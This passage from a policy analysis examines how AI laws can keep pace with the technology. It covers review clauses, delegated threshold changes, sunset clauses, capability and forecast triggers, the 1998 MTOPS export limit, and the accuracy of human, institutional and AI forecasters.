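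The main objection to a general duty is that it moves the uncertainty from lawmakers to somebody else. *Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers settle before people act, from standards such as "reasonable care", whose content a court or regulator settles afterwards. Usually, rules cost more to write, while standards cost more for people to interpret when they decide what to do and for courts to apply.

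A 1932 American case shows how a court decides what a standard requires. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), the court held that operating a tugboat without a working radio receiver breached the duty of care, even though doing so was common practice. The court justified its ruling by comparing the cost of a receiver with the value of the cargo lost without it.

Suppose a provider decides in 2028 not to spend $5 million on monitoring, and a criminal then uses its model to do $200 million of damage to a hospital. By the tugboat reasoning, the monitoring was worth buying if it had more than a 2.5% chance of preventing such an attack. That chance depends on whether the model could carry out the attack, how many criminals could afford to use it, and whether they could have downloaded an equally capable open-weight model instead. A court in 2031 would therefore have to consider the same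 questions about capability, price and the open-weight lag that the legislature would have considered in 2026.

The uncertainty does remain, but moving it from the legislature to the provider and the court can still help. The provider in 2028 knows more than the legislature did in 2026, and the court has the evidence of an actual attack. However, the provider saves money if it decides that monitoring is unnecessary, so the duty works well only if a regulator or court can tell when that decision was unreasonable.

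A general duty is weakest against a catastrophe, because a court usually acts after the harm and a bankrupt developer can't pay for the damage an epidemic causes. That justifies a specific ban or testing requirement, even if the legislature might draw the line in the wrong place.

The number of people or companies that must follow a rule matters too. If five frontier developers each spend $1 million a year on advice about what "reasonable care" means, the total is $5 million. If 25,000 employers each spend $4,000 on the same question about hiring software, the total is $100 million, and many small employers will probably guess instead. They would be better off with a specific rule, even if the legislature had to correct it in 2029.

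## Legal devices that let a statute follow events

A legislature that chooses a specific rule can also decide in advance how the rule will change. The table lists the main legal devices for this.

| Device | Information it uses | Who decides | What changes in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review duty | An official report on whether the rule still fits | The legislature | Nothing until it passes an amendment |
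| Delegated change | Technical evidence | An agency or the European Commission | The number in the law |
| Start date tied to readiness | Whether standards or tests exist | Whoever certifies that they are ready | The day a duty begins |
| Relative threshold | The size of the largest training run | Nobody, because a formula sets it | Which models the law covers |
| Sunset clause | The calendar | The legislature | The law ends unless lawmakers renew it |
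| Capability trigger | Test results | A regulator or evaluator | A dormant duty begins |
| Forecast trigger | Probabilities of future harm | A regulator or forecaster | A dormant duty begins, ideally before the harm is possible |

### Reviews that only advise

SB 53 uses the weakest of these devices, an annual recommendation that the legislature does not have to follow. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to advise the legislature each year on any changes that three of the law's definitions need: those of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider recent evidence, similar federal and international thresholds, and the views of academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies, as well as how simple, verifiable and predictable each definition is.

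The first report is due on 1 January 2027. In August 2026, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, listed none as filed. The California Department of Technology considered only public comments that arrived before 1 June 2026.

Ordinary California statutes take effect on the 1 January after the year they pass. Even if the legislature accepts the first recommendations at once, an amended definition would not apply until January 2028, 19 months after the public comments closed. If training compute grew fivefold each year over that period, the largest training run would become almost 13 times as large. Lawmakers can make an urgent bill take effect immediately, but only with a two-thirds vote.

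The review clause requires the department to keep the first definition focused on models "at the frontier", so it should recommend a higher compute threshold as training runs grow. But the yearly review only has to consider who is covered, so it leaves out the definition of a critical safety incident, including its injury condition. Lawmakers might still learn of problems with that definition from the Attorney General, who must send them an anonymized summary of whistleblowers' reports each year from 2027.

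The clause does not require a forecast. A department that studies the models of 2026 could recommend a threshold that suits them but is too low by the time it takes effect. The legislature could reduce this risk by requiring the department to estimate how many models each threshold option would cover on the day an amendment could take effect and two years later.

### Letting an agency change the number

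The AI Act lets the European Commission change the compute threshold. Under the current text, reproduced in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act changes details of an EU law under powers that the law gives the Commission. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block the act within three months, or six if either asks for more time. If neither objects, the act becomes law without a vote in either body.

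The Commission has not used this power to change the threshold, despite calls to do so. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, and that the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states that September. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a change. Three months later, Parliament and the Council amended the AI Act in dozens of places but left the threshold unchanged, and in November it was still 10^25 FLOP.

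The wording of Article 51 may be part of the problem. It sets no date for a review, so the Commission can always decide that a change is not yet necessary. It also lists two developments that could justify a change, without specifying how to respond to them: algorithmic improvements, which are a reason to lower the threshold, and more efficient hardware, which is a reason to raise it.

An outdated threshold also does less harm in the EU than it would in California, because the Commission can correct individual cases. It can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, and the provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model's capabilities do not justify that classification. The Commission explained the procedure for making this argument in July 2025, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's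 Legal Edge, 2025). But considering dozens of separate arguments would take far more of the regulator's time than changing the threshold once.

The most detailed advice on using the power came from outside experts working for the Commission's research centre. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), Erben, Negele and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, reviewed twice a year. They wanted the EU to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models and use other rules for older capabilities that become cheaper to reproduce. They calculated that, because compute grows four- to fivefold a year, a threshold meant to last six months should allow for a doubling.

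Their figure of 10^26 might have served that aim only briefly, since about 30 models exceed it by the start of 2027 in Epoch AI's median scenario. The EU would therefore have needed the twice-yearly reviews as much as the new figure.

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations by 1 January 2027 setting a new compute threshold, and to update it every year, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. If the agency missed the first deadline, the original threshold of 10^26 would have stayed in force.

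But the agency could not have changed the bill's $100 million cost test, so even a much lower compute threshold would not have covered cheaply trained models such as DeepSeek-V3. A legislature that lets an agency adjust one of two linked tests should check whether the fixed one will make that power useless.

### Start dates that wait for standards

The timetable for the AI Act's high-risk rules depended on a forecast of when harmonized standards would be finished. These are technical documents that turn a legal requirement such as "accuracy" into steps an engineer can check, and companies were supposed to show compliance by following them. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish the standards by 30 April 2025. The rules for uses such as hiring were to start on 2 August 2026, which would have given companies 15 months to apply the finished standards.

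The standards were not ready, and many member states were late in appointing the authorities that would enforce the rules. The legislature had in effect forecast that the standards bodies, the national governments and the organizations due to inspect AI products would all finish on time. If each had an independent 80% chance of doing so, there was only a 51% chance that all three would.

In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other help with compliance. The rules for uses such as hiring would start six months after the Commission decided that enough help was available, and those for AI inside regulated products would start twelve months after that decision. Even if the standards were unfinished, the first group of rules would start by 2 December 2027 and the second by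 2 August 2028.

Member states and Parliament preferred the certainty of fixed dates. In comments collected by the Council of the European Union (2026), Denmark welcomed the move to "definitive deadlines". The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dropped the link to standards and kept the two latest dates as fixed start dates.

The link could only have made the rules start earlier. If the Commission had declared the standards ready in January 2027, the hiring rules would have started that July, five months sooner than they will now. If the standards had still been missing in December 2027, the rules would have started then under either version. The fixed date lets companies plan, but it removes the chance of earlier protection for job applicants.

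They also lost some later protection. Under the Act's transitional rules, a provider that has sold one unit of a high-risk system before the start date can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. The 16-month delay therefore extends this exemption to systems first sold during those months. Software providers update their products often, so many of these exemptions may not last long.

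According to the law firm Cooley, the final law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would have started. Until the last few weeks, a careful company had to prepare for a deadline that would probably move. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks Brussels mainly gave itself more time.

The new dates, like the old ones, rely on a forecast that the standards companies need will be ready in time, which now means by December 2027. This time the EU could ask forecasters a precise question, such as whether the Official Journal will list standards covering every high-risk requirement by 2 June 2027. If forecasters gave a low probability at the start of 2027, the EU would have time to publish simpler guidance instead of postponing the rules again.

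Linking a start date to readiness may allow people who want a delay to cause one, because the companies that would have to comply also help write the standards. The Commission's proposal included both a latest possible date, which limits what those companies can gain by working slowly, and a minimum notice period, which protects companies from a sudden start.

### Thresholds that move by formula

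A relative threshold keeps up with larger training runs without a vote or decision. The main legal difficulty is that a developer must know the number before it starts training. Erben and colleagues also warn that leading companies could move the threshold by choosing what to disclose, for example by revealing a very large run that lifts it above their competitors' models and their own smaller ones.

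One proposal would base the threshold on the trend across many frontier models instead of one record. A regulator could calculate the threshold each October and apply it to training runs that start in the next calendar year. One company's secrecy or boasting would then matter less, and no model would gain or lose legal duties halfway through training. The regulator would still need reliable reports from developers.

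A legislature could write a schedule of threshold increases into the statute instead of relying on developers' reports, but the schedule would depend on the legislature's own forecast. If a February 2025 law set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and multiplied it by four every year, the threshold would reach 1.6 × 10^27 in February 2027, more than three times the largest publicly known training run. The law might then cover no models, or only models whose developers keep their size secret.

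A schedule works better as a default that an agency can override. The threshold could double each year unless the agency publishes a different figure and its reasons. If the agency did nothing, as the Commission has with the AI Act's threshold, the scheduled increase would still take effect.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Lawmakers who use one therefore do not need to forecast how the law will go wrong, but they do need to forecast whether a future legislature will look at the evidence, renew the law out of habit, or let it lapse because it is busy with something else.

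American experience includes all of these outcomes.

- **Assault weapons.** Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years in 1994. It did not renew the ban, which ended in September 2004.
- **Surveillance.** The Patriot Act of 2001 gave 16 provisions an end date of December 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and repeatedly extended the other two, until they lapsed in March 2020.
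- **Cybersecurity.** A 2015 law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks lapsed on 30 September 2025, on the eve of a government shutdown. Congress revived it six weeks later. Few members had wanted it to end.
- **Exports.** The main law on export controls lapsed in August 2001. Presidents kept the controls going under emergency powers for 17 years, until Congress passed a replacement.

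These cases are too few to give a rate of renewal, and people remember the dramatic ones, but they do show that an end date alone does not produce a careful review. The gun ban had powerful opponents who only needed Congress to do nothing. An AI law would probably have them too, since a developer that dislikes a duty could end it by stopping lawmakers from agreeing on a renewal, without having to persuade them to repeal it.

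Drafters must also decide whether to count the time to expiry from enactment or from the day the law's duties begin. If the duties begin 18 months after enactment and the law expires three years after enactment, the duties last only 18 months, and lawmakers would have to begin debating renewal with perhaps a year of evidence. Counting the three years from the day the duties begin would double their time in force.

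A sunset suits some provisions better than others. A federal discussion draft of June 2026 proposed to override state AI laws for three years. An end date makes sense there because the states could start regulating again if Congress did nothing. A ban on helping people make biological weapons, however, should not lapse because of a government shutdown. For a rule like that, a legislature can make renewal the default. The Commission's power to adopt delegated acts under the AI Act, for example, lasts five years and then continues automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

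### Triggers based on capabilities or forecasts

A trigger lets a legislature enact a duty now that takes effect only if a specified event happens later. The most common proposal is a capability trigger, such as a test result showing that a model can build a working software attack without help. Evaluators can be late to notice that a model has the capability, their tests can become too easy, and a developer that grades its own models can influence the result.

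Abaluck (2026) also objects, in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, that tests may miss the capability that matters. Before a model reaches the level that triggers the law, it could become dangerous in a way nobody measured. Abaluck proposes using the forecast probability of a disaster as the trigger instead.

A government agency or its contractor would run several AI models inside secure facilities to produce the forecasts. The models would have access to the code, training records and research notes of every frontier laboratory. Each would independently estimate the chance of specific events over the next one, three, six and twelve months, assuming the laboratory followed its plans. If the combined risk was too high, the laboratory would have to pause development of new frontier models. It could resume after the forecast risk of resuming had stayed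 lower for a fixed period.

Abaluck gives an example of how exact the forecasts would have to be. The evaluators would assume that OpenAI releases a future model called GPT-7 before 1 June 2028 without enhanced safeguards against biological misuse. They would then estimate the chance that, by 1 June 2029, a biological incident kills at least a million people and access to the model is a substantial cause.

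Using a forecast as the trigger for a legal duty could keep the duty from starting too late. Suppose a duty to monitor users for software attacks began six months after a trigger instead of on a fixed date. If the trigger were a model's ability to build such attacks, Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have started the duty in October, after Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3. If a forecast had triggered the same duty in October 2025, monitoring would have begun in April 2026, when Mythos Preview appeared.

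That assumes the forecasters would have seen the capability coming. AI Digest's readers underestimated progress on hacking tests in 2025, and broad panels have usually erred in the same direction. Abaluck would first validate the AI evaluators against human forecasters, and would use human superforecasters alongside them until the AI evaluators are equally accurate. The evaluators would frequently forecast smaller events, such as security incidents and unreleased models' test scores, to show whether their probabilities can be trusted. This would be useful evidence, but an evaluator could predict test scores well and still misjudge whether a better score will lead to an epidemic.

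Random errors would also matter. Suppose the true risk stays at 0.5%, the law requires a pause when the monthly forecast exceeds 1%, and each forecast has an independent 5% chance of doing so. The chance of at least one unnecessary pause in a year is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. Requiring two high forecasts in a row reduces it to under 3%, but delays the response to a real danger by a month.

Abaluck leaves open what the probability threshold should be. A 10% chance of human extinction within a year would clearly require action, but the right threshold is probably far lower, and Abaluck calls for separate work on it. Abaluck also accepts that a high forecast shows only that some action is needed, not whether a pause, better safeguards or a narrower release would reduce the risk most.

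A legislature could use both kinds of trigger for different duties. A forecast of, say, a 10% chance that a capability will arrive within a year could trigger a duty for developers to build tests and prepare safeguards, which would cost fairly little if the forecast were wrong. More expensive duties, such as withholding a model, could wait for a test result or an official's decision. This would give up some of the early protection Abaluck wants, because nobody would pause development on a forecast alone, but courts and companies would probably accept it more readily.

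### The computer export limit of 1998

Congress has already tried to regulate fast-changing technology by writing a numerical threshold into a statute, with a procedure for raising it. In the 1990s, the US government wanted to keep powerful computers away from nuclear weapons laboratories in countries such as Russia and China. It measured a computer's power in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998, which became law in November 1997, required exporters to notify the government before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to any of about 50 countries. Any of five agencies could then demand a full licence application.

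The president could raise the limit, but had to send Congress a report and wait 180 days before the new limit took effect. Congress later reduced the wait to 60 days.

| President announces the change | New limit (MTOPS) | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Original limit in the Act | 2,000 | February 1998 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | January 2000 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | August 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | February 2001 |
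| January 2001 | 85,000 | March 2001 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | March 2002 |

The limit rose 95-fold in about four years, or roughly threefold a year. At that pace, a limit that fitted the market when it was announced was too low by a factor of 1.7 after a 180-day wait. In the autumn of 1999, while the first increase was waiting to take effect, Apple's new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, was fast enough to exceed the old limit, and Apple ran an advertisement showing it surrounded by tanks.

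Congress should have known from an available forecast that its limit was too low. *Building on the Basics* (1995), a study for the government by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, found that a limit made sense only between two levels of computing power. The lower level was that of the most powerful computers already so widely available that the government could not control who bought them. The upper level was the power needed for important military work. The study concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already beyond control, and expected the lower level to reach about 7,000 by 1997. Congress chose a limit well below either figure.

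In 1998 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, criticized the study, saying the researchers had too little evidence that these computers were uncontrollable and had not examined how the countries of concern would use them. This gave Congress some reason to distrust the forecast. But as computers continued to improve, presidents of both parties raised the limit five times, so the forecast was right about the direction of change.

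The law let the president change the MTOPS limit but not the choice to measure the speed of a single computer, and raising the limit could not fix the problems with that measure. In *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), GAO pointed out that a buyer could link many ordinary computers to get the power of a large one, even if every computer in the shipment was below the limit. Goodman and colleagues had also warned, in a 1998 follow-up, that buyers could expand a modest computer after delivery.

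An AI statute with a compute threshold could fail in the same way. Erben and colleagues describe a possible future in which developers keep reusing old base models and improve them with methods that need little extra compute. A compute threshold set at any level would then fail to separate the dangerous models from the rest. An agency that can only change the number would have to go back to the legislature, so a statute should at least require the agency to report when compute stops working as a measure.

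### Legal certainty and the limits of delegation

Companies reasonably complain about rules that keep changing. A large training run takes two to six months, according to Erben and colleagues, and developers commit the money before it starts. If an agency lowers a threshold during the run, a developer may have new duties that it did not budget for. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish a non-binding range for future thresholds, so that developers can plan and regulators can still respond to surprises.

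Companies could easily find a number that changes once a year by a known procedure more predictable than a vague term that stays the same. The AI Act's "systemic risk" is one such term. Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, argues that it is a flexible category that makes scientific uncertainty part of the law and leaves private companies to decide much of what it means.

Constitutions also restrict what a legislature can delegate. In the EU, the Commission can use delegated acts only for "non-essential elements" of a law, because the political choices belong to Parliament and the Council. It can therefore change the compute threshold, but the ban on apps that create non-consensual sexual images needed a full amendment. Legislatures will probably be able to update a list of banned uses only as fast as they pass ordinary legislation.

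In the United States, Congress can delegate more, as long as it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court reaffirmed that test in 2025 in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a case about telephone and internet subsidies. An instruction to keep a threshold at a level that covers the 20 most capable models would probably pass. The Court also allowed a private company to help run the subsidies because the government agency kept the final decision. Under Abaluck's proposal, a contractor could therefore run the evaluators, but an official should order the pause.

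Congress cannot copy the EU's method of supervision because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber of Congress may not cancel an executive decision on its own. Both chambers must pass a measure and send it to the president, who can veto it. The 180-day wait in the computer export law was a legal alternative that gave Congress time to pass such a measure before the new limit took effect.

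A statute could let an agency raise a compute threshold at once but require six months' notice before lowering it, except when a specific danger cannot wait that long. Developers rarely need much notice of an increase, because it removes duties. Lowering the threshold adds duties, and six months' notice would cover most training runs already under way.

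## Who could supply the forecasts

An agency that sets next year's compute threshold and the committee that reviews its decision both need a forecast of next year's training runs. Neither has to make the forecast itself, because six kinds of supplier could do it. These suppliers differ in how quickly they answer and which questions they handle badly.

| Supplier | How it works | Time to an answer | Known weakness |
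|---|---|---|---|
| Trend model | Extends past data | Hours, if the data exist | Misses sudden jumps |
| Expert panel | Surveys specialists and takes the median | About three weeks for a LEAP survey | Has mostly expected AI to progress too slowly |
| Superforecaster team | People with strong records research, argue and revise | Weeks | Most earned their records on geopolitics |
| Prediction market | Traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability | None, if a market already exists | Covers few of the questions a committee would ask |
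| Official body | Permanent staff publish forecasts on a schedule | Months or years to set up | Would start with no record on AI |
| AI system | A language model gathers evidence and makes several forecasts, which software combines | Under 90 minutes in one tournament | Has done badly on "what if" questions and on AI progress |

A committee should begin with a trend model, which is inexpensive and easy to check. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament did no better than a formula that extended the current trend, so any supplier whose forecast departs from the trend should explain why. But many questions, such as whether a company will publish the weights of its next model, have no past figures to extend.

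People can answer those questions, but slowly. The 2022 tournament ran from June to October, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that a superforecaster team costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. Most superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and Murphy and colleagues cite evidence that they stayed accurate on geopolitical questions for several years. This record is weaker evidence of skill at forecasting AI than of skill at forecasting geopolitics.

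Prediction markets supply forecasts quickly if someone has already opened a market on the question. Alexander complains that they cover only a small sample of general-interest questions and that people exploit the resolution criteria. Few traders would probably bet on how many American firms use AI in human resources.

### How a budget office checks itself

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency of the US Congress, is a good model for an official forecaster. CBO projects federal revenue, spending and the deficit for the current year and the following decade, assuming that current laws stay the same. Each winter it compares its projections for the latest year with what happened, after removing the effects of laws that Congress passed in the meantime. CBO's director described this practice in *The Accuracy of CBO’s Recent Baseline Projections* (Swagel 2024), addressed to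 a House committee that had asked about errors in the deficit forecast.

The latest audit, by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026), found that its June 2024 projection of 2025 revenue was 6% too low, about the same as its average error since 1983. Its spending projection was 2% too low, compared with an average error of 3%. CBO did far worse on customs duties, projecting $76 billion when the government collected $195 billion, because the administration raised tariffs. CBO doesn't try to predict such decisions. It still counts the difference as an error, but also publishes totals without customs duties to show how much of the error came from the tariffs.

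The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) also evaluates its economic forecasts. *CBO's Economic Forecasting Record* (2023) uses four measures, including the average error, which shows whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low, and the average absolute error, which shows how far off they are in either direction. The 2025 edition compares CBO's forecasts, from as early as 1976, with those of the administration and two groups of outside forecasters.

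A legislature could give an AI forecasting office similar duties, but the office would need better data than the public has now. CBO can check its revenue forecasts against the Treasury's accounts. Epoch AI's public list of models above 10^25 FLOP has no entries from after mid-2025, and many of its figures are estimates. The law would therefore have to require developers to report their training compute to the office, in confidence if necessary.

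The office would also need a different measure of error. CBO divides each error by the actual amount, which makes the customs error 61%, although actual receipts were 2.6 times the projection. If CBO had projected $195 billion and receipts had been $76 billion, the error would have been 157%. A forecaster judged this way can improve its expected score by guessing low. This incentive hardly matters when errors are around 6%, but some AI quantities double within months. Scoring the ratio between forecast and outcome would treat the actual and hypothetical customs errors equally, as a factor of 2.6.

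Lawmakers could then use the office's record to judge new forecasts. Suppose its one-year forecasts of the number of covered models have been off by a factor of 1.8 on average. If it now forecasts 80 models, the committee should check that its rule would work with anything from 44 to 144. The office should also publish the score of a simple trend formula, so that lawmakers can see whether its staff forecast better than the formula does.

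### What governments already ask for

Congress has already ordered one group of officials to forecast AI. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, summarises the order in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The section, part of the defence act that became law on 18 December 2025, required the Defense Department to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, hold quarterly meetings, assess where AI is heading and report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

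According to Lawfare, the committee's members are senior defence officials, and their subjects include artificial general intelligence, which the act does not define. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold say the committee's job is to make the department's policy on evaluating and governing advanced AI. The people who make the forecasts will therefore also decide how the department responds. AGORA's summary lists no requirement to give probabilities or score them later. Congress could ask for both when it receives the first report.

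The RAND Forecasting Initiative collects public forecasts on policy questions. In early December 2025 its forecasters gave a 1% chance that the federal government would enact a law that "substantively regulates" AI, or authorizes its regulation, before 1 January. They gave a 10% chance to new export controls on AI during 2025, down from 56% at the end of July. The defence act, which contains nearly two dozen AI provisions, became law less than two weeks after the 1% forecast. Most of the provisions that Basumallik and colleagues describe govern the Defense Department's own use of AI, so the answer depended on what counted as "substantively" regulating AI. Both questions are also about government action, whereas a legislature drafting a bill mostly needs forecasts of what AI developers and users will do.

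### AI systems as forecasters

Metaculus has compared a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots with a team of its professional forecasters, or Pros, in six seasons since 2024. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the method used in early 2026. Both teams forecast the same 99 questions, drawn from a tournament that covered subjects such as petrol prices and Tesla deliveries. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it together. The bots had an hour and a half and could not see the Pros' forecasts.

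If an event happened after the bots gave it probability b and the Pros gave it probability p, the bots' score was

100 × ln(b / p)

For example, if the bots put the probability at 60% and the Pros put it at 70%, the bots scored −15. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
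| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports a summer result very close to a tie. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance more than nine times in ten. The teams may still differ in skill. The 95% interval for the spring result ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the Pros could have had a real advantage of nearly five points. In the summer, four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot.

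ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* found superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points in October 2025. The best AI score had improved by 0.015 points in a year. At that rate, AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

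The institute also projected parity in June 2026 on questions drawn from data series and in August 2026 on questions from prediction platforms. If the overall score is an average of the two, AI systems that match superforecasters on both kinds of question by August must also match them overall by then. That would make the November date inconsistent with the other two, perhaps because the institute fitted a separate line for each.

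Parity probably came a few months before the November date. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above them on questions from prediction platforms. People had expected this to take longer. In a survey described in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark's human score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

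Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputes what the result means. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from people who worked largely alone and hardly updated them, although superforecasters normally work in teams and revise often. It also argues that AI systems may be copying market prices. Forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for instance, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

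The objection about old forecasts is strong, and the Forecasting Research Institute warns that its comparison becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also cited the Pros' "large margin" over bots on Metaculus, but that margin has since almost disappeared. A reader of the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that the benchmark favours humans because it compares one AI system with a crowd's median, which usually beats the crowd's individual members.

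The copying problem matters more to a legislature. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August and found that, after allowing for the number of tests, none clearly beat the market price it was given. The superforecaster median did not either. If a market exists, a committee can read the price itself, so it needs an AI forecaster mainly when there is no price to copy.

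Live competitions offer some evidence that the systems can do more than that. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reported in August that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, including first. A year earlier, he had written that they couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the rankings are public.

A committee can reasonably use these systems now for questions that resolve within a few months. It should trust them less on questions about AI. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year; in the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. The bots' good results also come from short-term questions. Those in the spring tournament resolved by May, while a statute may need a forecast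 for 2029.

### Forecasting what a bill would do

Lawmakers would also like to know what effect their bill would have. In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, held a two-day workshop to forecast the effects of AI policies. About 20 participants, a mix of Pros and specialists, started from four scenarios for 2030. They chose developments that would make each scenario more likely, picked policies that might affect those developments, and made forecasts with and without the policies in place.

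One pair of forecasts concerned policies on computer hardware. The median chances that more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 were 51% and 68%. The lower figure is presumably the forecast with the policies in place. The organisers counted developers as at the forefront if they had training runs within a factor of ten of the one that produced transformative AI.

That answer might help a committee worried about how many companies it must supervise, but each question had only five or six forecasts on average, so one person could change the result substantially. Suppose six people answer 30%, 40%, 45%, 57%, 75% and 80%, which gives a median of 51%. If the person who said 45% had said 79% instead, the median would be 66%, a change almost as large as the whole difference between the two forecasts. The organisers rated the forecasts' resilience as "low to moderate".

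Another problem, which more forecasters would not solve, is that a bill may pass because of the danger it addresses. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an alarming AI incident next year, and Congress passes a security bill 80% of the time if the incident happens and 20% of the time if it doesn't. Suppose also that the bill halves the risk of a serious attack whether or not the incident happens.

| | Risk of attack without the bill | Risk of attack with the bill |
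|---|---|---|
| After an incident | 20% | 10% |
| No incident | 2% | 1% |
| Overall forecast | 5.6% | 8.2% |

If Congress passes the bill, it will most likely do so after an incident, so an accurate forecaster would say that a serious attack is more likely if the bill passes. A careless reader would conclude that the bill is dangerous. A committee can avoid this mistake by asking for separate forecasts with and without an incident.

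Real bills involve many such factors, and ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations. Alexander points out that forecasting every combination would be an absurd amount of work for people but would cost only somewhat more with an AI system. About a year earlier, however, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to in November thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters. For now, people should make or at least check these forecasts.

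### Objections to relying on forecasts

A small change in a question's wording can change what the answer means. LEAP gave its panel three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, and first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid one. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030.

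Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The average share of the panel choosing "rapid" is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%, while the single most likely share is 10%. Someone who misread the question as asking for the chance of rapid progress would answer 20%, and one superforecaster admitted to misreading it.

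Critics also objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In that scenario, AI completes about half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Respondents could not choose "none of these". Some respondents, however, thought AI had already reached that level.

The institute corrected its report but defended the question. Researchers can score a forecast of how the panel will vote, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". Panelists can also choose the slow scenario as the "best match" if progress is even slower than it describes. Those are good reasons to ask about the vote, but a committee that wants to know what experts believe should also ask them for their own probabilities.

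It should also test different versions of a question before paying for forecasts. In a 2023 survey by the same institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million.

LEAP's experts disagree widely. A quarter of them expected AI-discovered drugs to make up at least half of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, and another quarter expected 10% or less. Legislators could not resolve the disagreement by trusting one profession, because economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar answers as groups. But the disagreement doesn't affect a bill that passes the importance test at both ends of the range.

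AI companies know the most about unreleased models, but they have money at stake. A company can attract investors by predicting rapid progress, or discourage regulation by predicting slow progress. A committee can limit this conflict of interest by asking companies for facts, such as the size of a training run, and leaving the forecasts to others. Using AI forecasters brings the conflict back, because AI companies make the models they run on. In Metaculus's spring tournament, the ten best-placed independent bot makers who answered a survey all used OpenAI's GPT-5 models, from GPT-5.2 onwards. A committee that asked all ten about a bill regulating OpenAI would be relying on OpenAI's technology for every forecast, and the bots could make the same errors.

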